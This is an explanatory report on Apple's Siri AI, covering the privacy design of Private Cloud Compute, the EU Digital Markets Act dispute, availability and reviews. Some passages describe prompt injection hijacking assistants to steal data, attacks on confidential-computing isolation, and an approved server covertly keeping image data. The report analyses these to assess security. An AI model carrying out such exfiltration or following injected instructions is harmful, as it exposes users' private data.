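Apple could identify users if it recognised the tokens it had issued to each person, so it signs the tokens without seeing them. The phone multiplies a token *m* by *rᵉ*, where *r* is a secret random number and *e* is part of Apple's public key. Apple signs the product by raising it to the power of its private exponent, *d*. The keys are chosen so that *rᵉᵈ* = *r* in the modular arithmetic they use, so the result is *mᵈr*. The phone divides this by *r* to get *mᵈ*, a valid signature on *m*.

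As a result, no single party should have both the user's identity and the request:

| Party | User's account | IP address | Content of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's identity service | Yes | Yes | No |
| The relay | No | Yes | No |
| Apple's gateway | No | No | No |
| The server running the model | No | No | Yes |

This works only if Apple and the relay company don't share IP addresses with each other. The content of a request can also identify someone, for example if the prompt includes an email with the user's name and address. In that case, the user's privacy depends on the server not keeping any data.

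"Stateless" may also be less strict for conversations than it sounds. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policy documents, recorded a new contents list for Apple's PCC Security Guide that includes a "Multi-Turn Agent", which holds a connection open "with bounded cross-request state". A server can therefore apparently keep some data between messages while the connection lasts, so the phone may not have to resend the whole conversation for every follow-up. The server could still delete everything at the end, but personal data would stay there longer than it would for a single question.

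PCC's protections don't extend to requests that Siri passes to ChatGPT, and they don't prevent prompt injection.

### What changed in June 2026

Until June 2026, every PCC server ran on Apple's own chips. Apple took high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and checked the server again when it reached the data centre. That June, Apple extended PCC to NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud, which run AFM 3 Cloud Pro. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the five requirements stayed the same. But Google owns and hosts these machines, so Apple now had to protect users' data from Google.

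It does this partly with confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. The processor isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so even the cloud company's own software on the same machine can't read it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe the hardware from Google's side:

- Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, on the main processor.
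- NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs extend the protection to the chips that run the model.
- Google's Titan chip helps ensure that nobody has tampered with the machine or the way it starts up.

Each of these vendors supplies a root of trust, the piece of hardware on which a chain of proofs depends. Someone who steals its signing key can forge attestations for altered software. Apple requires proofs from at least two roots of trust, made by independent companies, for any component that could leak user data, so a key stolen from one of them isn't enough to forge the proofs.

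Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC, so nobody can secretly change or delete old entries. The ledger should make it much harder for an attacker to secretly add their own machine, even one with genuine chips.

### Does the isolation hold?

Apple's argument for the Google version has three premises: the hardware isolation holds, outsiders can and do inspect the software, and Apple alone decides which software runs. If all three are true, Google can host the requests without being able to read them.

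NVIDIA describes the isolation in absolute terms, writing that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, is more cautious in its position paper on confidential computing, which discusses the technology's current limitations and advises customers to account for the remaining risks.

Researchers have got around this kind of isolation in two main ways. In a side-channel attack, the attacker runs software elsewhere on the machine and infers secrets from indirect evidence, such as how long operations take. In a physical attack, someone with physical access to the machine taps the connection between the processor and its memory.

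Apple replies that it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It applies its transparency rules to all the software on the machine, including Google's, not just to the isolated part. This is a good answer to side-channel attacks, because the attacker has to run code on the machine, and altered software should fail attestation.

Apple's safeguards are weaker against physical attacks. A probe on a memory connection changes no software, so the server's attestation would still look normal. Using two roots of trust makes attestations harder to forge, but doesn't stop someone from reading data out of a genuine server. Apple depends on Google's physical security to keep attackers out and on non-targetability to limit what they get. The isolation probably holds against Google's administrators and remote intruders. A well-funded attacker inside the data centre might read some requests, but would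 have trouble finding a particular person's.

### What outsiders found when they looked

Outsiders can inspect the original version of PCC. In October 2024, alongside *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple released the Security Guide and a Virtual Research Environment that runs PCC software on a Mac. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reported that Apple also published some of the source code and offered rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws. The security company Trail of Bits had already called the design "far better than many other existing designs", though not flawless, in an early assessment, *PCC* (2024).

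Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's devices do follow the published protocol. They also found no sign that earlier requests affected later answers. A stateless server should behave like that, but so would one that stored requests without using them. Their tests of the tokens turned up several faults:

- A "one-time" token worked between two and five times.
- The servers accepted one device's one-time tokens together with another device's long-lived token, although Apple's documentation says they check for this.
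- The servers didn't check the signature on long-lived tokens, although the published source code includes that check.
- A value stored with each one-time token links it to the phone's long-lived token.

The first three faults affect who can use the service but don't let anyone read a request. The link between tokens matters more for privacy, because someone who controlled a server could use it to tell that several requests came from the same phone, but not whose phone it was.

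The missing signature check also shows that the published source code doesn't fully describe what the live servers do. Apple doesn't provide reproducible builds, so researchers can't compile that code and confirm that it produces the program Apple runs. They can examine the finished program instead, but this is slower and makes it easier to miss something.

The security company Sentry reported a more serious finding in July 2026. Its *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. An attacker who could supply the server's configuration could write files with full administrator rights. In the research environment, Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, used this flaw to redirect the server's telemetry, the operating data it reports, to a machine he controlled. Apple paid him $150,000, which Amir (2026) also reported in *Apple Pays Sentry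 Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*.

The flaw bypassed both the rule that only approved measurements may leave a server and the attestation that is supposed to reveal tampering. According to Wondrasek's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27* (2026), attestation covered the installed software but not the configuration files that the attacker could change. A phone could therefore have accepted a server that was sending data to the wrong place. Apple has fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, and Wondrasek found no indication that anyone had used it against users. Selmanaj demonstrated it on a simulated server, and an attacker would still have needed a way to supply the configuration to a real one.

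Apple also pays for an audit of how it prepares the servers. EY (2026) judged Apple's controls effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The auditors checked whether Apple gives certificates only to genuine, untampered servers, but did not check whether the AI service handles requests as promised.

### What Apple's approval can and can't prove

Apple devices trust only PCC software that Apple has approved with its cryptographic signature. This stops Google from installing a modified version that copies requests. But it also means users depend on Apple to approve only software that keeps the privacy promises.

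In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) tested what attestation can prove about approved software. They built two small servers that processed photographs, put both on an approved list and had a test client check their attestations. The client accepted both, and they returned identical files for all 27 photographs. But one had secretly saved about 48 KB of data from each photograph, enough to rebuild a 64-by-64-pixel copy almost perfectly. Although Husain and Nguyen were studying Apple Reference Image, which uses PCC to certify photographs, the same problem applies to any request.

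The saved data looked like a by-product of training a model. During training, software calculates a gradient for each parameter, which shows how changing that parameter would affect the model's error. For one unit in the network's first layer, the gradient of the weights equals the gradient of the bias (a constant added to the unit's input) multiplied by the image *x*, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers *x*.

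When the researchers took the dishonest server off the approved list, the client rejected it. Attestation had therefore worked as intended, and the mistake was approving that server. A fingerprint confirms which program is running, but someone has to read the program to find out what it does.

The experiment doesn't show that Apple keeps anyone's data. It used a simple simulation in which the dishonest server could save anything, while PCC restricts what can leave a server and erases its storage at each restart. To do the same, Apple would have to approve software that broke Apple's own rules and then publish it for researchers to examine.

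A weakness is that Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a software version after adding that version's fingerprint to the log, so phones may send data to software that no outsider has seen. The log can't prevent misuse during that time, but it preserves the evidence, which gives Apple a strong reason to avoid it.

Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, asks what happens if Google has to comply with a government request that wouldn't bind Apple. By the same reasoning, if the isolation holds, Google has no readable data to hand over and can't install software to collect any. The government would have to make Apple approve altered software, which would leave a permanent entry in the public log, or make Google help with a physical attack.

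### What has arrived on Google Cloud

In June, Apple said that Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer. Siri AI came out in September, and as of early December Apple does not appear to have announced that the full set is in place, though it may have finished without saying so.

Apple has updated the Security Guide, but apparently without adding the promised account of the Google version. The contents list that ConductAtlas captured on 14 August has many new chapters. None is named for Google Cloud, though some may cover the Google servers. ConductAtlas had recorded no further change by its last successful capture, on 21 October. In November, Husain and Nguyen still cited Apple's June announcement for the Google version's design.

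Apple also promised researchers access, through its bounty programme, to live PCC servers in a special research mode. It does not appear to have announced that this access has opened either. Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the isolated virtual machines, however, so that outsiders could inspect it.

All the independent findings so far concern PCC on Apple's own chips or a simulation. The audit ended before the move to Google, and no one appears to have published an outside test of the newer version. Apple's premise that outsiders inspect the software is therefore well supported only for its own servers.

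Users can't easily avoid the less-tested version, because the system orchestrator picks the model. The complex tasks that go to Cloud Pro are also likely to involve more personal data than simple questions do.

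## Rival assistants and the dispute with the European Union

Siri AI can search a user's messages and act inside apps because Apple built it into the iPhone's operating system. Other companies' assistants on the iPhone don't have that access. EU law requires Apple to give rivals equivalent access if it offers Siri AI on iPhones in the EU. So far, Apple has kept Siri AI off those iPhones instead.

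### Three degrees of openness

A phone maker can let people install a rival assistant as an app, have its own assistant pass questions to the rival, or give the rival the same access to data and actions as its own assistant. *No Siri AI in EU* (Tsai, 2026), a running collection of comments on the dispute, quotes an example from the developer Kyle Howells in which a user wants directions to a swimming spot that a friend recommended in a message.

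| Degree of openness | What the rival can use | What happens with the swimming request |
|---|---|---|
| A rival app on the phone | What the user types or attaches, and data any app may ask for, such as the calendar | The user has to find the message and copy it into the app |
| A rival that Siri passes questions to | The question and whatever Siri sends with it | The rival gets the question but can't search for the message |
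| A rival with the same access as Siri | Messages, the screen and actions in other apps | The rival finds the message and opens the directions |

A rival assistant is easier to reach through Siri than in a separate app, but it doesn't necessarily get more of the user's data that way. Its own app can request access to the calendar, whereas Siri controls what data it passes along with a question.

### ChatGPT and the Extensions plan

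Siri passes questions to ChatGPT, a rival assistant. Mendes reported that users of the June test version of iOS 27 could also choose ChatGPT themselves by holding down the text field in the Siri app and tapping "Ask…", which opened a menu listing only Siri and ChatGPT. Nothing Apple has published suggests that choosing ChatGPT lets it search the user's messages or operate other apps.

Under the Extensions plan that Bloomberg reported in March, services such as Gemini or Claude would have answered questions, as ChatGPT does, while only Siri could search and take actions. No such service appears to have joined ChatGPT by early December. Even the full plan wouldn't have settled the dispute with the EU, because that dispute is about equal access to the phone.

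OpenAI's experience suggests that being built into Siri may be less valuable than it sounds. According to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026), the deal went so poorly that OpenAI considered suing Apple. It doesn't appear to have sued, but in September its complaints appeared in a filing in a lawsuit involving SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. OpenAI had a reason to describe the results in ways that helped its case, so the filing is weak evidence of how many people used ChatGPT through Siri. The complaint is still plausible, because Apple decides how visible ChatGPT is in Siri, and Siri AI now answers many of the general questions that the old Siri would have passed to ChatGPT.

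On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over a different matter in federal court in California, along with OpenAI's hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees. Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets* says Apple alleges a coordinated scheme to take confidential information and speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices. ABC News' *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026) called the lawsuit "a major rupture" in the partnership. OpenAI replied in a blog post. Heisler (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Back At Apple Over Trade Secret Lawsuit*, thought the post did more to save face than to answer the serious allegations. The lawsuit is about hardware, so it won't show whether Apple treated ChatGPT fairly inside Siri.

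### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law for very large platforms, called gatekeepers. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces the law and decides which of a company's services it covers. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists Apple's App Store, Safari browser, iOS and iPadOS as covered. The Commission left out iMessage after Apple submitted evidence that it was not a gatekeeper for that service.

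Siri isn't on the list, but it uses iOS features covered by Article 6(7) of the DMA. Under that article, Apple must give other companies free and effective access, called interoperability, to the same hardware and software features that its own services can use. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide yearly turnover for a breach, and up to 20% for repeated breaches. Apple's yearly sales exceed $400 billion, so the 10% limit is more than $40 billion.

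The Commission has not designated macOS or visionOS, the system on the Vision Pro, so Apple offers Siri AI on both in the EU without having to open it to rivals. Siri AI on the Apple Watch needs a paired iPhone that also has Siri AI. TNW's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) reported that EU users would get it on the watch, but Apple's announcement rules this out.

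Google also faces this duty. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other AI services the same access to Android as its own assistant, Gemini. The Commission's draft measures from April would let competing assistants carry out tasks in Android apps, such as sending an email through the user's preferred app, ordering food or sharing a photo. These measures are the best public guide to what the Commission would expect from Apple.

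### Apple's argument

Apple made its case on 8 June, the day it introduced Siri AI, in Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026). The argument runs as follows:

1. As the regulators interpret the DMA, Apple would have to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data, and control over other apps, as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU.
2. Rivals would get this access without essential protections, and their assistants could act without the user's ongoing visibility and control.
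3. This would be dangerous, because attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos or to change files and settings.
4. A new intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, would let rivals use the same features safely, but Apple would need 18 months to phase it in.
5. The Commission rejected this plan and all of Apple's other proposals.

Apple concluded that it could not launch Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no date for a launch there. Greg Joswiak, its head of marketing, told reporters that the Commission was asking for "a very risky experiment" on tens of millions of users.

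### Does the law demand this much?

Lefebvre (2026) points out in *Siri AI en Europe* that Apple's argument starts from a real obligation. Apple is also right about the timing, because the Commission has refused to let Siri AI launch before rival assistants have access.

Apple's claim that regulators want rivals to have "nearly unlimited access" is misleading, because the law ties a rival's access to Siri's. Apple therefore sets the limit when it decides what Siri can do. The abilities Apple describes as alarming include reading and sending messages, opening files and acting across apps, all of which it advertises in Siri AI. If Apple considers an ability too dangerous for any assistant, it can withhold it from Siri and would then not have to offer it to rivals.

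Apple's announcement also omits that, according to the Commission, rivals get equivalent features "subject to user consent". ChatGPT would therefore still need a user's permission to read their messages after Siri AI launched.

The claim about protections is harder to judge. The European Commission writes that a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its operating system, hardware and software features, if it can justify them. Apple could therefore keep some safeguards when it opens the phone. But an assistant could leak a user's messages without damaging iOS, and it isn't obvious that a rule about the system's integrity covers such leaks. When it describes the rules for app stores, the Commission also mentions measures that help users protect their security, but it mentions none when it describes Article 6(7).

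Apple has some reason to worry about confirmations too. In a March 2025 decision on watches, headphones and other connected devices, the Commission said that access for rivals must not involve "additional user friction". If the Commission applied that principle to assistants, Apple could not make ChatGPT ask before sending a message when Siri sends the same message without asking, but Apple could make both ask. Apple's claim that assistants would act without the user's control doesn't follow from the decision, and nothing in the Commission's published documents supports it. Regulators may have said something in private meetings that does, but neither side has published a record of those meetings.

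### Would equal access be unsafe?

The danger Apple describes is mainly prompt injection, which also threatens Siri AI, so it can't by itself justify giving Siri access that no other assistant gets. Apple also needs a reason to think that rivals would handle the access worse.

Apple designed its own servers so that they can't keep a user's data, while a rival could store the same messages under a looser policy. The user's consent doesn't fully solve this problem, because a chat also contains messages from friends who haven't agreed to share them.

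But Apple already accepts similar risks elsewhere. Tsai notes that people can install mail and calendar apps that include AI, and that some connect directly to the user's account, which gives them more access than searching mail on the phone would. On the Mac, Apple lets ChatGPT operate the whole computer once the user has gone through a series of warnings. Apple hasn't explained why warnings are enough on a Mac but not on a phone, though a phone may hold more sensitive data and be easier to misuse.

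The developer Amy Worrall, also quoted by Tsai, thinks the two sides start from different assumptions about trust. The EU's position, as she reads it, is that a gatekeeper may not treat itself as more trustworthy than other companies, so users should decide whom to trust. A reader of Tsai's blog suggested, as a compromise, that Apple set one privacy standard and reject any assistant that failed it. This would address the storage problem better than consent alone, but the Commission might object if the standard were so specific to Apple's servers that only Apple could meet it.

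The evidence supports strict safeguards for every assistant that can read messages and act in apps. It gives much less support for letting only Siri do so for 18 months.

### The Trusted System Agent

Apple proposed the Trusted System Agent in November 2025, according to Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri*. It would be a layer of software between the user's data and other companies' assistants. Apple has published no technical description, but for the swimming request such a layer might work like this:

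1. ChatGPT asks the layer for messages about swimming.
2. The layer checks that the user has allowed this, searches the phone and returns only the matching messages.
3. ChatGPT works out which place the friend meant and asks the layer to open directions to it.
4. The layer carries out the action, after a confirmation if the action is risky.

Howells objects that this would leave the clever part to Apple's software, because ChatGPT would see only what the layer returned. His objection is weaker than it looks, because Siri AI's language model doesn't read the whole inbox either. It depends on a search that returns a few items. ChatGPT would be on equal terms if it could use the same search as often and as freely as Siri.

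The layer would be a problem if it restricted rivals more than Siri. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reported that Apple's proposal protected privacy by limiting the data that virtual assistants could access. It is unclear whether Siri would face the same limits. Tsai compares the idea to BrowserEngineKit, Apple's framework for rival web browsers, which he describes as an intermediate layer that Apple doesn't itself rely on. Apple could defend the layer much more easily if Siri had to use it, since any fault would then affect Apple's own product too.

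The larger problem is that, according to Politis, Apple has not built the layer and wants approval before it starts. A Commission official told the Financial Times in July that Apple had offered a general concept without details of how it would work, and had focused on getting permission to delay compliance. Joswiak said in June that none of Apple's engineers were working on a solution, because the company no longer knew what to build.

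Critics found it ironic that Apple asked the Commission for an answer in advance, when Apple tells developers to build and submit an app before it will say whether it approves. Tsai has some sympathy for Apple, because building something that a regulator may reject is risky, but he thinks a company that submits nothing doesn't look serious.

The DMA has a procedure for settling what compliance requires, called a specification proceeding. The Commission works with the gatekeeper, takes outside comments on a draft, and issues binding measures within six months, without imposing fines. It used this procedure for Apple's connected devices and opened a proceeding for Google's AI features, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have opened one for Siri AI. That weakens the Commission's complaint that Apple's proposal was vague, since it could use a proceeding to specify the details.

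### The 18 months

If the 18-month phase-in had begun with the September release, it would have ended in March 2028. Apple described a gradual rollout, so some access might have come earlier, but it hasn't published the stages. If Apple had started work when it proposed the layer, the 18 months would have ended in May 2027.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the request was for an exemption, which he called "not an option". *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) quotes him comparing the Commission to a police officer who wouldn't exempt a driver from the speed limit.

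The Commission has been less strict than the comparison suggests. Its March 2025 decisions gave Apple staggered deadlines for opening features that its own devices already used. Apple has more than two years, until June 2027, to finish opening automatic audio switching, which moves sound between a user's devices. The Commission also allows Apple up to 18 months to develop a solution when another company makes a complex request for access. Apple could fairly argue that its timetable for the Trusted System Agent was no longer than one the Commission had already accepted.

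But those deadlines applied to features people already had, and the Commission could hardly ask Apple to switch them off in the meantime. Siri AI was new, so delaying it would not take it away from anyone in the EU. The Commission also feared that a head start would entrench Apple in a market that is still forming. Il Sole 24 Ore summarises the Commission's view as a refusal to let Apple launch its own assistant before others could compete effectively. The fear is reasonable, since people who already rely on one assistant have less reason to try another.

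Apple's record doesn't help its case for more time. TNW cites a March 2026 count by the Free Software Foundation Europe, a campaign group, in which none of 56 formal requests for access had led Apple to develop a new solution. Some of those requests may still have been in progress, but Apple had rejected at least ten on technical grounds. Given those figures, a regulator could reasonably doubt that rivals would have full access after 18 months.

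### Whose decision was it?

According to Chan, Regnier said on 9 June that withholding Siri AI was Apple's decision alone, because nothing in the DMA prohibits new products. The statement is literally true, since the law doesn't ban Siri AI and the Commission hasn't ordered Apple to withhold it.

It is also incomplete. Apple could lawfully launch Siri AI on iPhones only if it also gave rivals equivalent access, which it hasn't built. Launching without that access would risk a very large fine. Apple's "due to DMA" explanation is incomplete too, because it leaves out Apple's choice not to build the access beforehand.

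Both sides agree that the Commission refused the 18-month plan, but they describe the refusal differently. Apple says the Commission turned down a safety solution. *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (Neowin, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that Apple "did not develop proposals" that would comply, and the Q&A says Apple had no concrete proposal beyond an exemption. The July remarks to the Financial Times make these accounts easier to reconcile. Apple did propose an intermediary, though only in outline, and the Commission rejected a launch before it was ready. Apple has never clearly said that the Commission rejected the idea of an intermediary.

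Regnier also said that under Apple's plan only Siri AI, "by the way, powered by Google", would have an equal chance with iPhone users. This overstates Google's role, since Apple trained the models behind Siri AI with Google's help. His point about competition does not depend on Google's involvement.

So far, the dispute has given rivals such as ChatGPT no more access to EU iPhones than they had before June, because Apple must give them the same access as Siri AI only if it offers Siri AI on those phones. The Commission has prevented Apple from getting a head start, but European users have neither Siri AI nor a rival with the same abilities. Gruber argued that this does Apple little direct harm, because customers who switched to Android would find Google under the same pressure.

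### The talks since June

Apple has dropped this kind of objection before. In February 2024 it announced that it would remove Home Screen web apps (websites that behave like apps) in the EU, saying the DMA would create security problems. It reversed the decision on 1 March, after talks with the Commission. The first Apple Intelligence features reached the EU in April 2025, about six months after their US launch. Neither case was as difficult as Siri AI, but both show that Apple sometimes changes its public position.

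Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, spoke by video on 30 June with Henna Virkkunen, who oversees the EU's digital rules. The Commission called the talks "constructive", according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, noted that neither side said what they had agreed, and inferred that they had agreed on very little.

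In early October, Gurman estimated that EU users would have to wait about five more months at best, until roughly March 2027. According to van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, Gurman suspected that Apple was also holding Siri AI back strategically, hoping that frustrated customers would pressure the Commission. Apple has not confirmed this, but it would fit both the unusually harsh wording in June and Joswiak's statement that nobody was working on a solution.

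Apple's tone softened the following week. In June it had accused regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively", but in the small print for its products of 13 October it said it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). It also said there that it would not sell its new HomeView, a home tablet with a speaker, in the EU.

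The most hopeful report, mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2 November 2026), is second-hand. It relays a podcast in which Malte Kirchner said he had heard at an Apple event that the outlook was better than the small print suggested. mobiFlip thought an agreement over alternative app stores had helped, and guessed that Siri AI would reach the EU with iOS 27.5 in spring 2027. The site had long suspected that Apple was using the DMA to distract from an unfinished product, but that can't be the whole reason for keeping Siri AI off iPhones in the EU, because Apple already offers the same beta on Macs there.

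The spring dates from Gurman and mobiFlip are estimates. To meet them, Apple would have to build in a few months something it had said would take 18 months, unless the Commission accepts a simpler solution or a partial launch. As of early December 2026, neither Apple nor the Commission appears to have announced an agreement or a release date.

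## Who has Siri AI and how well it performs

Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones in the EU because of Apple's dispute with the Commission. Elsewhere, it requires a recent device and a supported language, which also limits who can review it. For example, three reviewers compared it with Google's Gemini in the summer of 2026, when Apple was testing only the English version, and all three used an iPhone 17 Pro or Pro Max.

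### Devices, languages and the waitlist

Apple released Siri AI on 14 September and the first additional languages on 26 October, according to its *Newsroom* (2026). The languages were French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, the five Apple had promised at its September iPhone event (Engadget, *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*).

Ternus told analysts in November that the September release was for users of US English. But *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Apple's October material for a new Apple TV listed English-language Siri AI in eight markets, including the UK, India and Australia. Children under 13 can't use Siri AI.

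Apple reportedly used the waitlist during the beta to work out how much server capacity it needed, according to PhoneArena's *Don't expect instant access to Siri AI when stable iOS 27 drops* (2026). The writer got access in less than an hour in June, while some other testers waited a couple of weeks. Apple had dropped the public waitlist by 6 November.

Siri AI runs on devices that support Apple Intelligence. Some of them can also run Core Advanced, the model behind the expressive voices, which needs 12 GB of memory.

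| Device | Runs Siri AI | Also runs Core Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max and models from the iPhone 16 onwards | iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max, and presumably newer models with 12 GB |
| iPad | Latest iPad mini, and iPad Air or Pro with an M1 chip or newer | M4 chip or newer, with 12 GB |
| Mac | Models that support Apple Intelligence | M3 chip or newer, with 12 GB |

Sources disagree about whether the standard iPhone 17 has the stronger model. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) includes it, but a June news report reposted in techyes.pages.dev's *Apple siri ai update wwdc* (2026) lists only the iPhone Air and 17 Pro. The June list is more likely to be right because the standard iPhone 17 has 8 GB of memory.

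### Why China doesn't have it

When Apple announced Siri AI in June, it said regulatory requirements would keep the assistant out of mainland China for now, according to TechNode's *Apple delays AI-powered Siri in EU and China over regulatory hurdles* (2026). China restricts foreign AI technology, so Apple has had to work with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu to offer any Apple Intelligence features there.

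China first approved Apple Intelligence in July, according to *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026), but Apple needed another approval before it could launch the features to the public. In October, China's industry ministry gave Apple permits to add Alibaba's Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang models to iPhones. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) cites the South China Morning Post for the permits and Bloomberg for Apple's release plans. Chinese users will get basic features such as photo editing, with limits on text generation, but not Siri AI or Image Playground, Apple's image generator.

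Levytam (2026), in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*, reported that testing would begin on 4 November and that Apple Intelligence features would reach iPhones in China in December. The first test version of iOS 27.3 included some of these features, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence arrives in China via iOS 27.3 developer beta* (2026).

Apple does not appear to have given a date for Siri AI in China. Apple would probably have to change much more to release Siri AI there than to release photo editing, because it trained the assistant's models with Google's help and runs the most capable one in Google's data centres.

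### How much people use it

Ternus said on Apple's 2 November earnings call that Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day. This figure covers all of Siri, including the old version on devices that can't run the new one. Apple didn't say how many people use Siri AI or what share of devices run it, according to Rijo. AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026) says Apple "revisited" the number on the call, so Apple had probably given it before, and it isn't evidence that people have used Siri more since September.

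A count of requests also doesn't show how many people made them. The same total could come from 250 million people making ten requests each or a billion making two or three. The count doesn't measure quality either, since someone who repeats a misheard request adds two to the total.

Kevan Parekh, Apple's chief financial officer, said that Siri AI's cloud costs would count against Apple's services business. *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026) quotes his explanation that Apple will also treat Siri AI as part of what people pay for when they buy a device. Apple will therefore record part of the revenue from each sale gradually over the device's life, as it already does for Maps and iCloud.

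Siri AI has daily limits, which most paid iCloud+ plans will raise. Apple has a reason to set them because each server request costs it money. 9to5Mac reported that Apple confirmed the limits at its September event. *Apple ships Siri AI today but not in the EU or China* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Apple had still not disclosed the caps on release day.

### Three meanings of "works well"

An assistant that "works well" may understand the request, give a true answer or complete the action. If a review says only that Siri AI "worked" or "failed", readers may not know which of these the reviewer meant.

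In August, PhoneArena's writer found that Siri AI in the seventh developer beta sometimes cut off long spoken prompts or misheard them. *The New Siri AI*, a blog review from the same beta season, also considers Apple's dictation a bit behind, but the reviewer found that the language model could usually work out the request even when the transcript was wrong.

A reviewer who asks Siri AI about an unfamiliar subject may mistake a fluent answer for a correct one. In Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI*, the reviewer asked for the efficiency results from his own review of an electric Audi and a comparison with a Lucid he had also tested. He had written about both cars, so he was in a good position to confirm that the figures were accurate. Siri AI can also understand a question and still get the answer badly wrong. It told Cult of Mac's tester that a spreadsheet of 49 computers listed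 2.

Siri AI's ability to complete an action in an app depends largely on whether the developer has declared that action through App Intents. *The New Siri AI* reports that the assistant can usually find a declared action and use it correctly. If the action hasn't been declared, Siri AI says it can't help and often lists the steps for the user to follow. The same is true of Apple's own apps and settings.

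A reply like that is honest and shows that Siri AI understood the request, but it leaves the task undone. A pass-or-fail score would count it the same as a message sent to the wrong person, which is much worse for the user.

### Siri AI against Gemini

Android Authority's *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (2026), published about a week after WWDC, is the most detailed of the three comparisons. The reviewer used the first developer beta on an iPhone 17 Pro and gave both assistants the same tasks.

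| Task | Siri AI | Gemini | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a restaurant recommended in a text, check its hours and draft an email about lunch | Did all of it on the first try | Found the hours and wrote a reply, but couldn't find the text | Siri AI |
| Plan the day from personal data | Used overdue tasks, the lunch plan and an event from email | Found nothing in the inbox | Siri AI |
| Explain what is on the screen | Gave a short summary | Gave a longer summary | Tie |
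| Write an article about the band Gorillaz in the reviewer's style | Decent, but too clinical | Closer to the reviewer's style | Gemini, slightly |
| Follow a spoken conversation with corrections and sudden changes of topic | Followed it | Followed it | Tie |
| Make a photo of the reviewer look as if it was taken in Tokyo | Inconsistent likeness, in front of an office block | Better likeness and lighting | Gemini |
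| Continue a conversation on another device | Worked on an iPad | Worked in a browser on a Mac | Not scored |

Siri AI and Gemini each won two tasks and tied on two, so the better choice depends on which tasks matter most to the reader. The reviewer cared most about personal data and was impressed with Siri AI, but thought Gemini's ability to work on any device might matter more to most people.

The restaurant task is the best evidence for Siri AI, although one of the article's highlighted quotations overstates the result. According to the quotation, Siri AI needed only "one request", but the article describes a second prompt for the email.

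Several of Gemini's failures with personal data may also have had a single cause, such as a fault in the account or its permissions. The reviewer had connected Gemini to Messages and the inbox, but it couldn't find the lunch invitation in messages, a test invitation in email or anything useful for planning the day. If one fault was responsible, these failures would suggest that Gemini was harder to set up or less reliable that day, not that it is generally bad at searching email. Repeating the test with a second Google account would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

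The reviewer suggested that Gemini had an advantage in the writing test because it could draw on years of work in Gmail and Google Drive. The result is therefore weak evidence of which model writes better when both have the same material.

The reviewer preferred Siri AI's voice after hearing the version that the Core Advanced model produces on the iPhone 17 Pro. The improvement was "less dramatic" on an iPad Air that couldn't run that model. Someone with an iPhone 15 Pro shouldn't expect the voice the reviewer heard on the iPhone 17 Pro.

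### A less favourable week

The reviewer at Tom's Guide spent a week with the developer beta, also on an iPhone 17 Pro, and concluded that Siri AI was nowhere near as capable as Gemini. He had used Gemini for more than a year and had several habits that Siri AI couldn't support:

- In the Siri app, he asked it to replace the background of a car photo with a beach. It couldn't do this or make basic adjustments to the photo.
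- He asked it to turn a PDF of a car's price sticker into an infographic, as Gemini does for him. It couldn't do that either.
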